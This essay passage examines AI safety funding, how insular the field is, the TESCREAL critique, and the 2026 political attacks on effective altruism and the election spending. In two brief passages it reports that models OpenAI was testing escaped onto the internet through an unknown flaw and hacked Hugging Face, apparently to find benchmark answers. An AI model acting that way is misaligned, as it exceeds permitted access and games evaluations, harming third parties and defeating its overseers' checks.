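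Ahmed has since used a stronger phrase, "epistemic monoculture", in the title of a talk announced in the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). Her later interviews with people working on alignment only partly fit that phrase. She told Overthink that most of them were very earnest and that not all were effective altruists or longtermists. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with experts in the field, found them more divided than outsiders might expect. But one of the questions was which research would reduce existential risk the most, so the interviewer took that goal for granted. If the agenda-setting argument is right, we should expect people in the field to agree on the problem while arguing about solutions.

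The paper appeared in a special issue that Metcalf edited with Jenna Burrell, also of Data & Society, for work on power that contributors had struggled to publish. Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf called the process supportive, and said earlier reviewers elsewhere had complained that some of the papers were too negative or generalised too much. The findings may still be right, but critics fault the AI safety forums for roughly the same thing, having work reviewed by people who share the author's starting point. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, concedes that AI safety researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths by building their own intellectual world.

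### Counting who works with whom

If safety researchers keep to themselves, they should mostly write papers with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI's risks between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard any that weren't mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

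Roytburg and Miller labelled papers by their vocabulary. Papers that matched only safety terms counted as safety, those that matched only ethics terms counted as ethics, and the 9.5% that matched both counted as mixed. They then labelled each author by combining the scores of that author's papers. In a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they found that 83.1% of co-authorship links connected authors in the same camp.

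The percentages Roytburg and Miller give for each camp imply that about half the links would stay within one camp if researchers ignored the divide when choosing co-authors. The actual figure of 83% is well above chance, and their tests with randomised networks also show this. But specialists usually write with others in their own field. Heart surgeons mostly write with heart surgeons, for example, which doesn't mean they are avoiding dermatologists. To tell whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart, someone would have to run the same count on other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics, which Roytburg and Miller don't do.

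Their method would also produce a high figure for almost any pair of fields. Two people who write a paper together both receive its score, so collaborating makes their labels more alike. The effect is large for someone with only two papers. One of their checks, shuffling the labels at random, doesn't solve this problem because it removes the built-in resemblance along with any real preference. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote separately.

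Some of the other results make the gap look smaller:

- 51% of the authors with two or more papers are mixed, which means their work matched terms from both lists.
- Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, against 23.6% of safety pairs and only 15.0% of ethics pairs. On this measure, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within reach of a random safety researcher than of a random colleague in ethics.
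- The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps, which the paper treats as a sign of fragility. With shuffled labels the figure is still 53%, so most of this dependence on a few people has little to do with the divide.

The camps don't match the donors' network very well either. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list, so a paper from GovAI could easily count as ethics. "Jailbreaking" (tricking a model into breaking its rules) is on the safety list, so a company engineer with no ties to effective altruism could count as safety. The sample leaves out preprints and company reports, and the study didn't cover who paid for the research. It is decent evidence that safety and ethics researchers mostly work with others in their own camp, but it can't show that donors caused this.

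### What the two fields write about

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, March 2026) compares the content of AI-ethics and AI-safety research. Its 1,770 ethics papers come from the two main AI-ethics conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference entirely of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added papers from 35 organisations and from individual researchers to an earlier collection, for a total of 1,780. The organisations include GovAI, RAND, the Future of Humanity Institute and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, along with Anthropic, Google and Meta. This safety sample is closer to the donors' network than Roytburg and Miller's sample, but still far from identical to it.

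The pair used a computer to compare the wording of titles and abstracts. One of them then read the abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk. Ethics papers focus on discrimination, injustice and facial recognition, and only they discuss topics such as the treatment of workers by management software. Safety papers focus more on catastrophe, attacks on models and AI systems that improve themselves.

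Most of the safety work is surprisingly ordinary. Its most common category of risk is a badly specified system, which covers poor modelling choices, models that fit their training data too closely and unreliable benchmarks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both safety and ethics researchers study, among them AI systems that nobody can interpret, inflated test scores and weak governance. The two fields still approach these risks differently. On governance, for example, ethics researchers mostly want to know who is liable, while safety researchers often want systems to be technically reliable.

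The two sets of abstracts have also grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. If a donor-funded view of AI were taking over research, one would expect ethics papers to move towards safety instead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the recent convergence may come from AI writing tools that make all papers sound the same. Motive is also hard to infer from an abstract, since someone might study benchmarks because they fear extinction. Still, the mapping is hard to reconcile with the view that this research is mostly speculation about superintelligence.

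### Does it work, and how likely is the disaster?

Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made a more direct objection. She and several colleagues argue that people who discuss AI too readily assume that it works, which they call the fallacy of functionality. Ahmed explained on Overthink that this false assumption can enter during a product's design, marketing, deployment or use. Warnings about extremely powerful AI can make this worse by helping to advertise the product. An adviser who has spent years thinking about superintelligence might not ask whether a welfare office's new software can read a payslip.

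The best reply is that a system can fail at one job and be dangerously good at another. AI has also become far more capable since Raji and her colleagues published their argument in 2022, so "it doesn't work" is now a weaker general answer to fears about AI. Malfunction is also a large part of what safety researchers study. Raji's point is still a good one about particular products, and the engineers Horizon recruits should be well placed to act on it.

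Suresh Venkatasubramanian, of Brown University, helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. He has asked what the claims of catastrophe are based on, how likely the catastrophe is and how certain anyone can be. The blueprint shows what he wants governments to do instead. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, explains that the blueprint treats safety as keeping risks acceptably low when people use a system normally, with independent audits and with discrimination counted as a harm. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, used "safety" mainly to mean preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses. Wang points out that a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

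Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, take a similar line after reviewing the assumptions behind claims of existential risk. They want people to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how society actually uses AI. (Whether extinction risk really does take attention from present harms is a separate question.)

The critics' opponents can answer that a probability can be unknown without being small. Governments regulate nuclear reactors partly to prevent accidents that have never happened, many of which an audit of normal use would miss. But this argument defends planning for catastrophe as one part of safety, and the critics complain that it has become the whole field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the critics some support. They argue that the simplest definition of the field would cover any research that aims to reduce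 harm from AI, but that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were narrower.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the origins of these ideas in an article on the "TESCREAL bundle", published in the same issue of First Monday as Ahmed's. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, broadly, hopes of using technology to surpass human limits, live far longer and spread into space. Gebru and Torres regard all seven as one overlapping tradition with roots in the eugenics movement.

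Torres, who spent ten years in these circles and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that the profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft pay for AI but not why the leading AI companies exist. In Torres's account, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were involved in the movement long before they co-founded DeepMind, which they did because they thought superintelligence would be the most important event in history. Torres says much the same of OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that the movement produced both the race to build AGI and the people who warn about it. Torres says even the most pessimistic of them want AGI eventually, and that for many of them "humanity" includes whatever replaces our species, so they may mean something different by "preventing human extinction" than a legislator would assume.

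*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the thesis to AI companies' frameworks for handling dangerous models. It argues that the companies wrote these frameworks without public deliberation, and that the conditions that oblige a company to act don't include harms to Black people. If so, the origins of the ideas matter because they affect rules that companies now follow.

The thesis's best evidence is the history of the companies, but where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Karl Pearson was a eugenicist, and the standard measure of correlation he gave statistics still works. The bundle also groups people who would give a government opposite advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks companies must stop building superintelligence, while Sam Altman runs one that is trying to build it. They may share a distant hope, but knowing that is of little use to someone drafting a bill this year. Torres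 accepts that many employees of these companies reject the ideas or have never heard of them.

Torres also thinks that without these ideologies we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI, which seems too strong. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s while seeking money from the Rockefeller Foundation for a project meant to reproduce every feature of human intelligence. Wang notes that in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a "catastrophe" in which increasingly capable machines come to dominate people. Both examples predate effective altruism and longtermism by about half a century.

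Some scientists reached the same worry without the donors' help. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades before Open Philanthropy existed, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Stuart Russell is a weaker example because Open Philanthropy has funded him from the beginning. A fellow who warns a senator about advanced AI may be repeating what she heard in a student group, but Hinton, one of the field's founders, shares that concern.

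Donors can still amplify a worry they didn't invent, so this reply doesn't answer Metcalf's version of the complaint. He believes that most work on AI is already practical and useful but lacks the money, attention and coherence that the TESCREAL network has. He advised policymakers to fund sociotechnical research, which studies AI together with the people and institutions that use it. Another donor could fund that research without any fellowship having to close.

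## The case that the network is a hidden political campaign

Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed earnest. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar until March 2026, is more suspicious. He thinks a few rich donors fund many groups that look independent, and that these groups frighten the public about AI, which leads to rules that slow American companies down. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, supplied much of his evidence. By September 2026, Trump and the Pentagon were making a cruder version of the argument.

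It's possible to accept some of this and reject the rest. A few donors could pay for most of these groups without directing them, and groups that do work together could still be right about the dangers of AI.

### How the charge developed

Sacks began by criticizing Anthropic. On the All-In podcast in May 2025 he complained that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept choosing "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". He agreed that people should worry about AI escaping human control or destroying jobs, but said there was no evidence for so much alarm and suspected an agenda. By October he was accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic collection of his remarks. Regulatory capture means getting regulation to serve the companies it should restrain.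 A large company can afford compliance costs that would put a startup out of business, so strict rules may protect it from competition.

In August 2026 Sacks made the same complaint about a proposed body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited in line. This is an argument about policy, and its merits don't depend on whether donors funded anyone.

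Sacks brought donors into the argument in November 2025, when he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. As the journalist Eva Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and blamed "propaganda money" for the difference. But Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which has the same two percentages, puts Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, even though the Dutch are not the main target of American donors.

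Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt for his claims about the money. In December 2023 she wrote in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that effective altruist organisations, mainly Open Philanthropy, had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. By late 2025 her figure was over $1 billion and her map of the field had hundreds of entries. She concluded that the movement was "top down" rather than grassroots. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organisation supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also wanted the technology's benefits.

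Weiss-Blatt got her 2023 figures from the funders' websites and public databases, so the grants weren't secret. The billion dollars includes research, and her map includes university laboratories, so the total isn't a publicity budget. Still, someone who watches a video about killer AI may not know who paid for it.

Some of the money does pay for persuasion. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make AI safety content by April 2026, and its application form mentioned spending $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). One paid collaboration between ControlAI, a British nonprofit, and a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, compared with about 8,000 for all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and early 2026. As Ahmed noted, donors also pay for journalists. The Dossier's *$7,600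 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article, describes the Tarbell fellowship, which places reporters in newsrooms such as NBC News and Bloomberg for up to two years and gets a significant part of its money from Open Philanthropy. The Dossier argues that this explains why the press covers AI "like a horror film". To show that, it would need to compare the fellows' stories with those of other reporters on the same beat.

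Some Trump supporters suspect that donors have influenced their own side too. Humans First, a campaign group aimed at Trump's voters, got more than 60 loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, to sign a letter asking Trump to vet powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a role in the group's origins, which led some Trump allies to wonder whether it was "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement. Bannon, though, has his own following, and his distrust of Silicon Valley didn't depend on donors' money.

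### The campaign of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had about 170 million views when DataRepublican described the reaction in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. Right-wing influencers asked whether the post was part of a campaign, began tracing grants, and kept finding links to effective altruism. One of the first organisations they picked out was METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

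METR became a bigger target a few days later, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development and for outside evaluators to have much the same access to AI companies as employees do. He named METR as a possible evaluator. The New York Post responded with a story about the ties of METR's staff to effective altruism and to Amodei. Arvinte (2026) summarised the story for Romanian readers in *„Altruismul Eficient”, ideologia „Woke” și schemele șefilor AI*. It is reasonable to ask about an inspector's ties, even for someone who supports the inspections. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* went much further and called the plan an AI cartel, in which the leading companies would use costly rules to shut out smaller ones and then negotiate with China.

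The administration joined in that week. An official Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Trump told the head of Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax". In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he predicted that people would soon find out the doomers were working for someone hostile to American interests. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, compared the movement to Marxism-Leninism (Yáñez-Richards, 2026, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*). At a Politico summit, Sacks called the latest warnings political theatre manufactured by advocacy groups and the press (Formosa Deportiva,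 *As White House shields the AI gold rush*).

"Hoax" is a much stronger claim than the one Sacks made in May 2025, and it came at a bad time. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked another company.

The following week a memo attacking the movement began circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) attributes it to an unnamed Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House. AFP later called it "a White House memo" in an article for Khaleej Times, which gives it more official standing than Curi and Caputo's reporting supports. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "shrimp over families", and called Amodei's connections "the Anthropic knot". Much of the memo is about veganism, abortion and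 rights for digital minds. These topics may embarrass Amodei in front of conservatives, but they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

### What The Stanford Review found

On 29 October The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, published the most detailed attempt to prove coordination. Its reporters allege a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. They connect six events:

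1. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed the hack.
2. Members of Congress introduced AI bills two days later.
3. On 28 July employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.
4. In late August METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published an investigation of the hack.
5. Coxon resigned.
6. Amodei published his essay, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business endorsed it within hours.

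The events happened, but the Review's account of them isn't always reliable. It describes the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as a call to slow AI down, but the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories didn't ask for a pause, and one of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Other outlets, including CNN, also reported the letter as a call for a slowdown. The Review also says that Anthropic donated to two of the legislators. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so this money must have come from employees or a political committee. The Review also presents Jaan Tallinn as the founder of the Future of Life Institute,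 when he was one of several.

To connect the people behind these events, the reporters count five kinds of link.

- **Common donors.** Two groups that share a funder probably share some of its views. That doesn't show that they planned anything together, or that the funder asked them to. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of OpenAI too, and nobody thinks it arranged the July incident.
- **Past jobs.** Few people can investigate a swarm of AI agents, and most of those who can have worked at the same handful of places. Donors spent years trying to create a field like this. The overlap is good evidence that they succeeded, and it makes similar opinions more likely, but it would look the same if nobody had coordinated anything.
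- **Marriages, housemates and former partners.** Some of these ties matter. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, once shared a home with Amodei and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, according to The Standard. Amodei's insistence that he isn't an effective altruist doesn't make the connection go away. But a marriage is mainly a reason to check for conflicts of interest in particular decisions. It can't show who planned an open letter.
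- **Accounts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.** This is the weakest link, because anyone can open an account. The Review calls Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a "fellow effective altruist". Crawford promotes technological progress, and in 2021 he used the forum to ask what his camp and the effective altruists disagreed about.
- **The timing of posts.** The Review says that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and that a lawyer at Encode AI, a nonprofit that helped organise the July letter, was among the people who reposted him within 15 minutes. His account had no followers. If these times are right, the interview was clearly arranged beforehand, and some of the people who shared the post had probably heard about it in advance.

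The timing is therefore decent evidence that Coxon planned his announcement and had help. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher outside the administration, reached a similar conclusion in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic and timed his announcement with the support of like-minded people. But Goertzel also thinks the fear is sincere. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* also treats the exclusive interview as a sign of staging. It adds that Coxon has no impressive technical background, though Goertzel calls him "the real thing technically". Whistleblowers and politicians often give one newspaper a story in advance, and doing so tells us little about whether the story is true.

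That falls far short of showing a plan covering all six events. The first event was OpenAI's admission of an embarrassing failure of its own product. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was testing models on a set of hacking problems when the models used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers. Effective altruists didn't cause this. The later agreement between rival companies was also less sudden than the Review suggests. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI's Sam Altman said on the day of the July letter that the industry might have to pace development. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the idea at the time.

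More likely, people who had prepared for years saw an opportunity and took it. Two nonprofits were ready to help with a letter, METR had staff who could investigate, and Coxon's friends knew some journalists. Much the same happened in bioethics. Having these people in place gives the donors real influence over what happens after an accident, but it doesn't mean that the donors invented the accident or that their experts misjudged it. To show that there was a single plan, the Review would need messages or documents in which the people involved discussed one, and it doesn't provide any.

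The investigation's method would also implicate the Review. Peter Thiel co-founded the paper, and Sacks and Joe Lonsdale edited it as students. Thiel and Sacks worked together at PayPal, Thiel and Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, and Lonsdale has funded the main political group opposing strict AI rules. That amounts to a common donor, several past jobs and a well-timed article published a few days before an election, but it would still be silly to conclude that Sacks ordered the investigation.

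### Would people worry without the donors?

Effective altruists mostly reply that they aren't organised enough to run such a campaign. The movement has no leader or spokesperson, and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", since global health gets much more of the money. Peter Singer writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he first took the Pentagon's post for satire, and he cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. The estimate is good evidence against the memo's claim that effective altruists care more about shrimp than people, but it doesn't explain how the AI money works. One geneticist at an effective altruism conference told AFP, as praise, that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI risk seriously even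 today, which Sacks could quote as an admission of the movement's influence.

Polls show wide public worry about AI. A Politico survey found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). CNBC found that 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, while 32% wanted them to continue. These polls alone can't refute Sacks, because he claims the campaign produced the worry.

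If the donors set out to make Americans afraid of extinction, they spent a lot of money and mostly got a backlash driven by other groups' concerns. They had been funding work on extinction risk for about a decade by April 2026, when the Inquirer reported research in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on relationships. The research came from the Seismic Foundation, which wants people to care more about AI safety and so had no reason to play down its own cause. Much of the anger in 2026 was about data centres, which 43 cities voted to restrict in November. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes traditional safety advocates as "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, behind environmental and labour groups.

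That had started to change by the autumn. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week after Coxon's resignation as in the previous year. Shor also found that 64% thought AI could well threaten humanity's survival. So the publicity probably worked, although AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Mowshowitz also argues that the companies can't be trying to spread fear, since they discourage current employees from talking about extinction. But that argument is weaker now that more than a thousand employees, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, have signed the July letter.

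Some of the worried people have no obvious connection to the donors. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, became alarmed about Anthropic's Mythos and other models that are good at finding security flaws, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. Sacks, whose venture firm invests in AI, persuaded Trump to delay an order giving the government early access to new models. Trump later signed a weaker version, with up to 30 days' access instead of 90. Wiles and Bessent then met other worried officials almost daily for months, The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* reports, citing The Wall Street Journal. They seem to have worried first about cyberattacks, not extinction, but it's hard to call Wiles a product of effective altruism.

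Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders are weaker examples of independent concern about AI than they look. Both spoke at a conference on AI's dangers that the Future of Life Institute hosted in Washington in September, according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*.

### The election money

By 2026 a political campaign for stricter AI rules did exist, and much of it appeared in public filings. Public First, a network of political groups, launched in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. Both networks include super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

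Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. CNBC's tally of federal filings up to 20 October, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, was lower, at about $34 million for Leading the Future and $39 million for groups that want stronger safeguards. The higher figures include the last two weeks of the campaign and probably some state races. On either count, the side that wants more regulation spent more, which weakens the view that it is the underdog.

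Its money comes partly from Anthropic and people connected to it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. That condition may matter less than it sounds, because a restricted gift can free up other money. Sacks is right that a company with a financial interest in the rules is helping to pay for the campaign. The same is true of the other side, where Leading the Future's biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR News, 2026) reports that Leading the Future raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

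The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost by four points. OpenAI employees were so angry that Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. In November, 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many of them were in safe seats. Both networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million.

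The industry's side has also hidden some of its persuasion. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, paid for a social media campaign in which marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China. According to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, which relays a Wired investigation, one lifestyle influencer labelled her post as an advert but didn't at first say who had paid for it.

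## The case from inside the field against relying on a few donors

Some people who fear that AI could kill everyone also think their field relies on too few donors. Many of them live on those donors' grants. They think this dependence makes the work worse, though they don't suspect the donors of a plot. Applicants may hold back criticism that could lose them a grant, and people may adopt a donor's opinions without checking them. When a donor leaves, a line of research can lose all its funding at once. Outsiders also have less reason to trust findings from people who share a funder.

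The main funder, Open Philanthropy, accepts part of this argument. Its Alexander Berger wrote in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) that relying so heavily on one funder "represents a structural risk".

### Fear of offending a funder

In December 2021 two young researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had given over $14 million, and Kemp worked at the Cambridge centre that Jaan Tallinn co-founded. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the study of existential risk rests on a "techno-utopian approach". Its proponents think a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, much of it in the lives of enhanced or digital successors to humans. They believe that failing to reach that future would be a catastrophe and that we have an overwhelming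 duty to prevent it.

Cremer and Kemp object that few people hold these beliefs, and that the beliefs affect which dangers count. Under Bostrom's definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if nuclear war had wiped it out. The beliefs may also affect policy. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord calls AI the largest existential risk of the next century, yet he recommends research into building advanced AI safely and doesn't recommend delaying or stopping it. A think tank then gave similar advice to British policymakers. Many people in the field have since come to support slowing AI down. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the likelihood of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having, and to let a much wider public decide that question.

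When the paper came out, Cremer said it had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. She said some senior scholars had privately told her and Kemp that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them and their institutes money from funders such as Open Philanthropy, and some had tried to stop publication. Others thanked them but asked not to be named. Cremer said she and Kemp didn't know whether the fear of losing grants was justified. William MacAskill replied publicly that he would be glad to fund criticism of this kind.

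There is little evidence that Open Philanthropy punished critics. Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished their paper as a chapter in an academic anthology. Someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in 2022 that MIRI had often criticised Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder to date, without hurting its chances of another grant. But MIRI was well known and two decades old. A doctoral student can't easily test a senior colleague's warning against criticising a funder, so she may keep quiet even if the funder would have welcomed her criticism. Because the best evidence of such self-censorship would be unwritten papers, it is very hard to measure.

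After Good Ventures cut some of its funding in 2024, Oliver Habryka told Moskovitz how people at Open Philanthropy felt about the cuts. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the rationalist forum LessWrong. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had produced "a chilling effect", but said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it.

Silence about Sam Bankman-Fried probably did more damage. In November 2022, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and their colleagues at the FTX Future Fund posted a resignation letter. The MIRI comment appeared below it, as did one from someone at Lightcone, who wrote that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for being dishonest and vindictive. Almost everyone who had passed on such concerns seemed afraid of retaliation and asked for confidentiality. Nobody the Lightcone commenter spoke to had expected large-scale fraud, but hearing the warnings might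 have made other people more careful about promoting him.

Lightcone took his money anyway, partly because it expected more freedom than other funders would allow. Another commenter suggested that grantees in this position state their reservations publicly when they accept a grant, so that everyone could see if the donor then cut them off. That seems a good norm, though following it would be riskiest for grantees who depend heavily on the money.

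### Borrowing the donor's opinions

A funder that publishes its reasoning can easily become an authority. In the 2024 discussion, Ozzie Gooen, a researcher in the movement, said he had met people who took Open Philanthropy's budget far too seriously. They assumed that however it split its money between causes, they would reach the same conclusion about their own money or time. Someone who chooses a career this way is relying on a calculation she hasn't seen.

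The budget also depends on more than calculation. Berger had explained that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved, so their views would influence some decisions that staff had recently made alone. Moskovitz said he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement. He also said there was no objective effective altruist view for him to defy, only "a complex jumble of opinions and path dependence and personalities". Anyone who copies the budget therefore adopts some of the results of those personal opinions and past choices.

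Transformer gives an example from technical research. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model, became very fashionable among new safety researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some language-processing researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked that their colleagues had joined in anyway because there was free pizza, students needed advisors and funders needed grant recipients.

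This is weak evidence that donors caused the fashion. Hendrycks has his own research priorities, and students may have been more impressed by Anthropic's results than by grants. Fields with hundreds of funders have fashions too. A better test would be whether grants for interpretability came before or after the growth in papers.

Hiring can keep shared opinions in place even if no donor pushes them. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew, because he had to vet strangers. This is sensible for a small nonprofit in a hurry, but it favours applicants who have already spent time in the field's offices and forums.

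### When the money stops

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, planning to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). Ten weeks later its team of five, including Beckstead and MacAskill, resigned. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

Korbinian Kettnaker had to drop out of his PhD at Cambridge when his FTX money fell through, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*. Grantees who had already been paid could also lose the money months later, perhaps after spending it. FTX's new managers, recovering money for its creditors, had asked recipients of contributions to repay them by 28 February 2023. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that researchers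 were trying to return grants before anyone could order them to. The University of Toronto was preparing to send back almost half a million US dollars, according to *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* (Brownell, 2023).

Open Philanthropy invited grantees stranded by FTX's collapse to apply for funding if they worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. It warned that its standards were rising and that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of them. The offer was generous, but losing the second large donor left people more dependent on the first. Moskovitz later said that when FTX appeared, he had felt the field was gaining a plurality of donors. After it collapsed, he became "quite fixated" again on the field's reliance on a few donors.

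Grantees can lose a donor even when there is no fraud. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that expanding into so many fields had stretched its leaders too thin. It also said that Open Philanthropy's staff hadn't made the decision, and that the decision wasn't a judgement on the value of the grantees' work.

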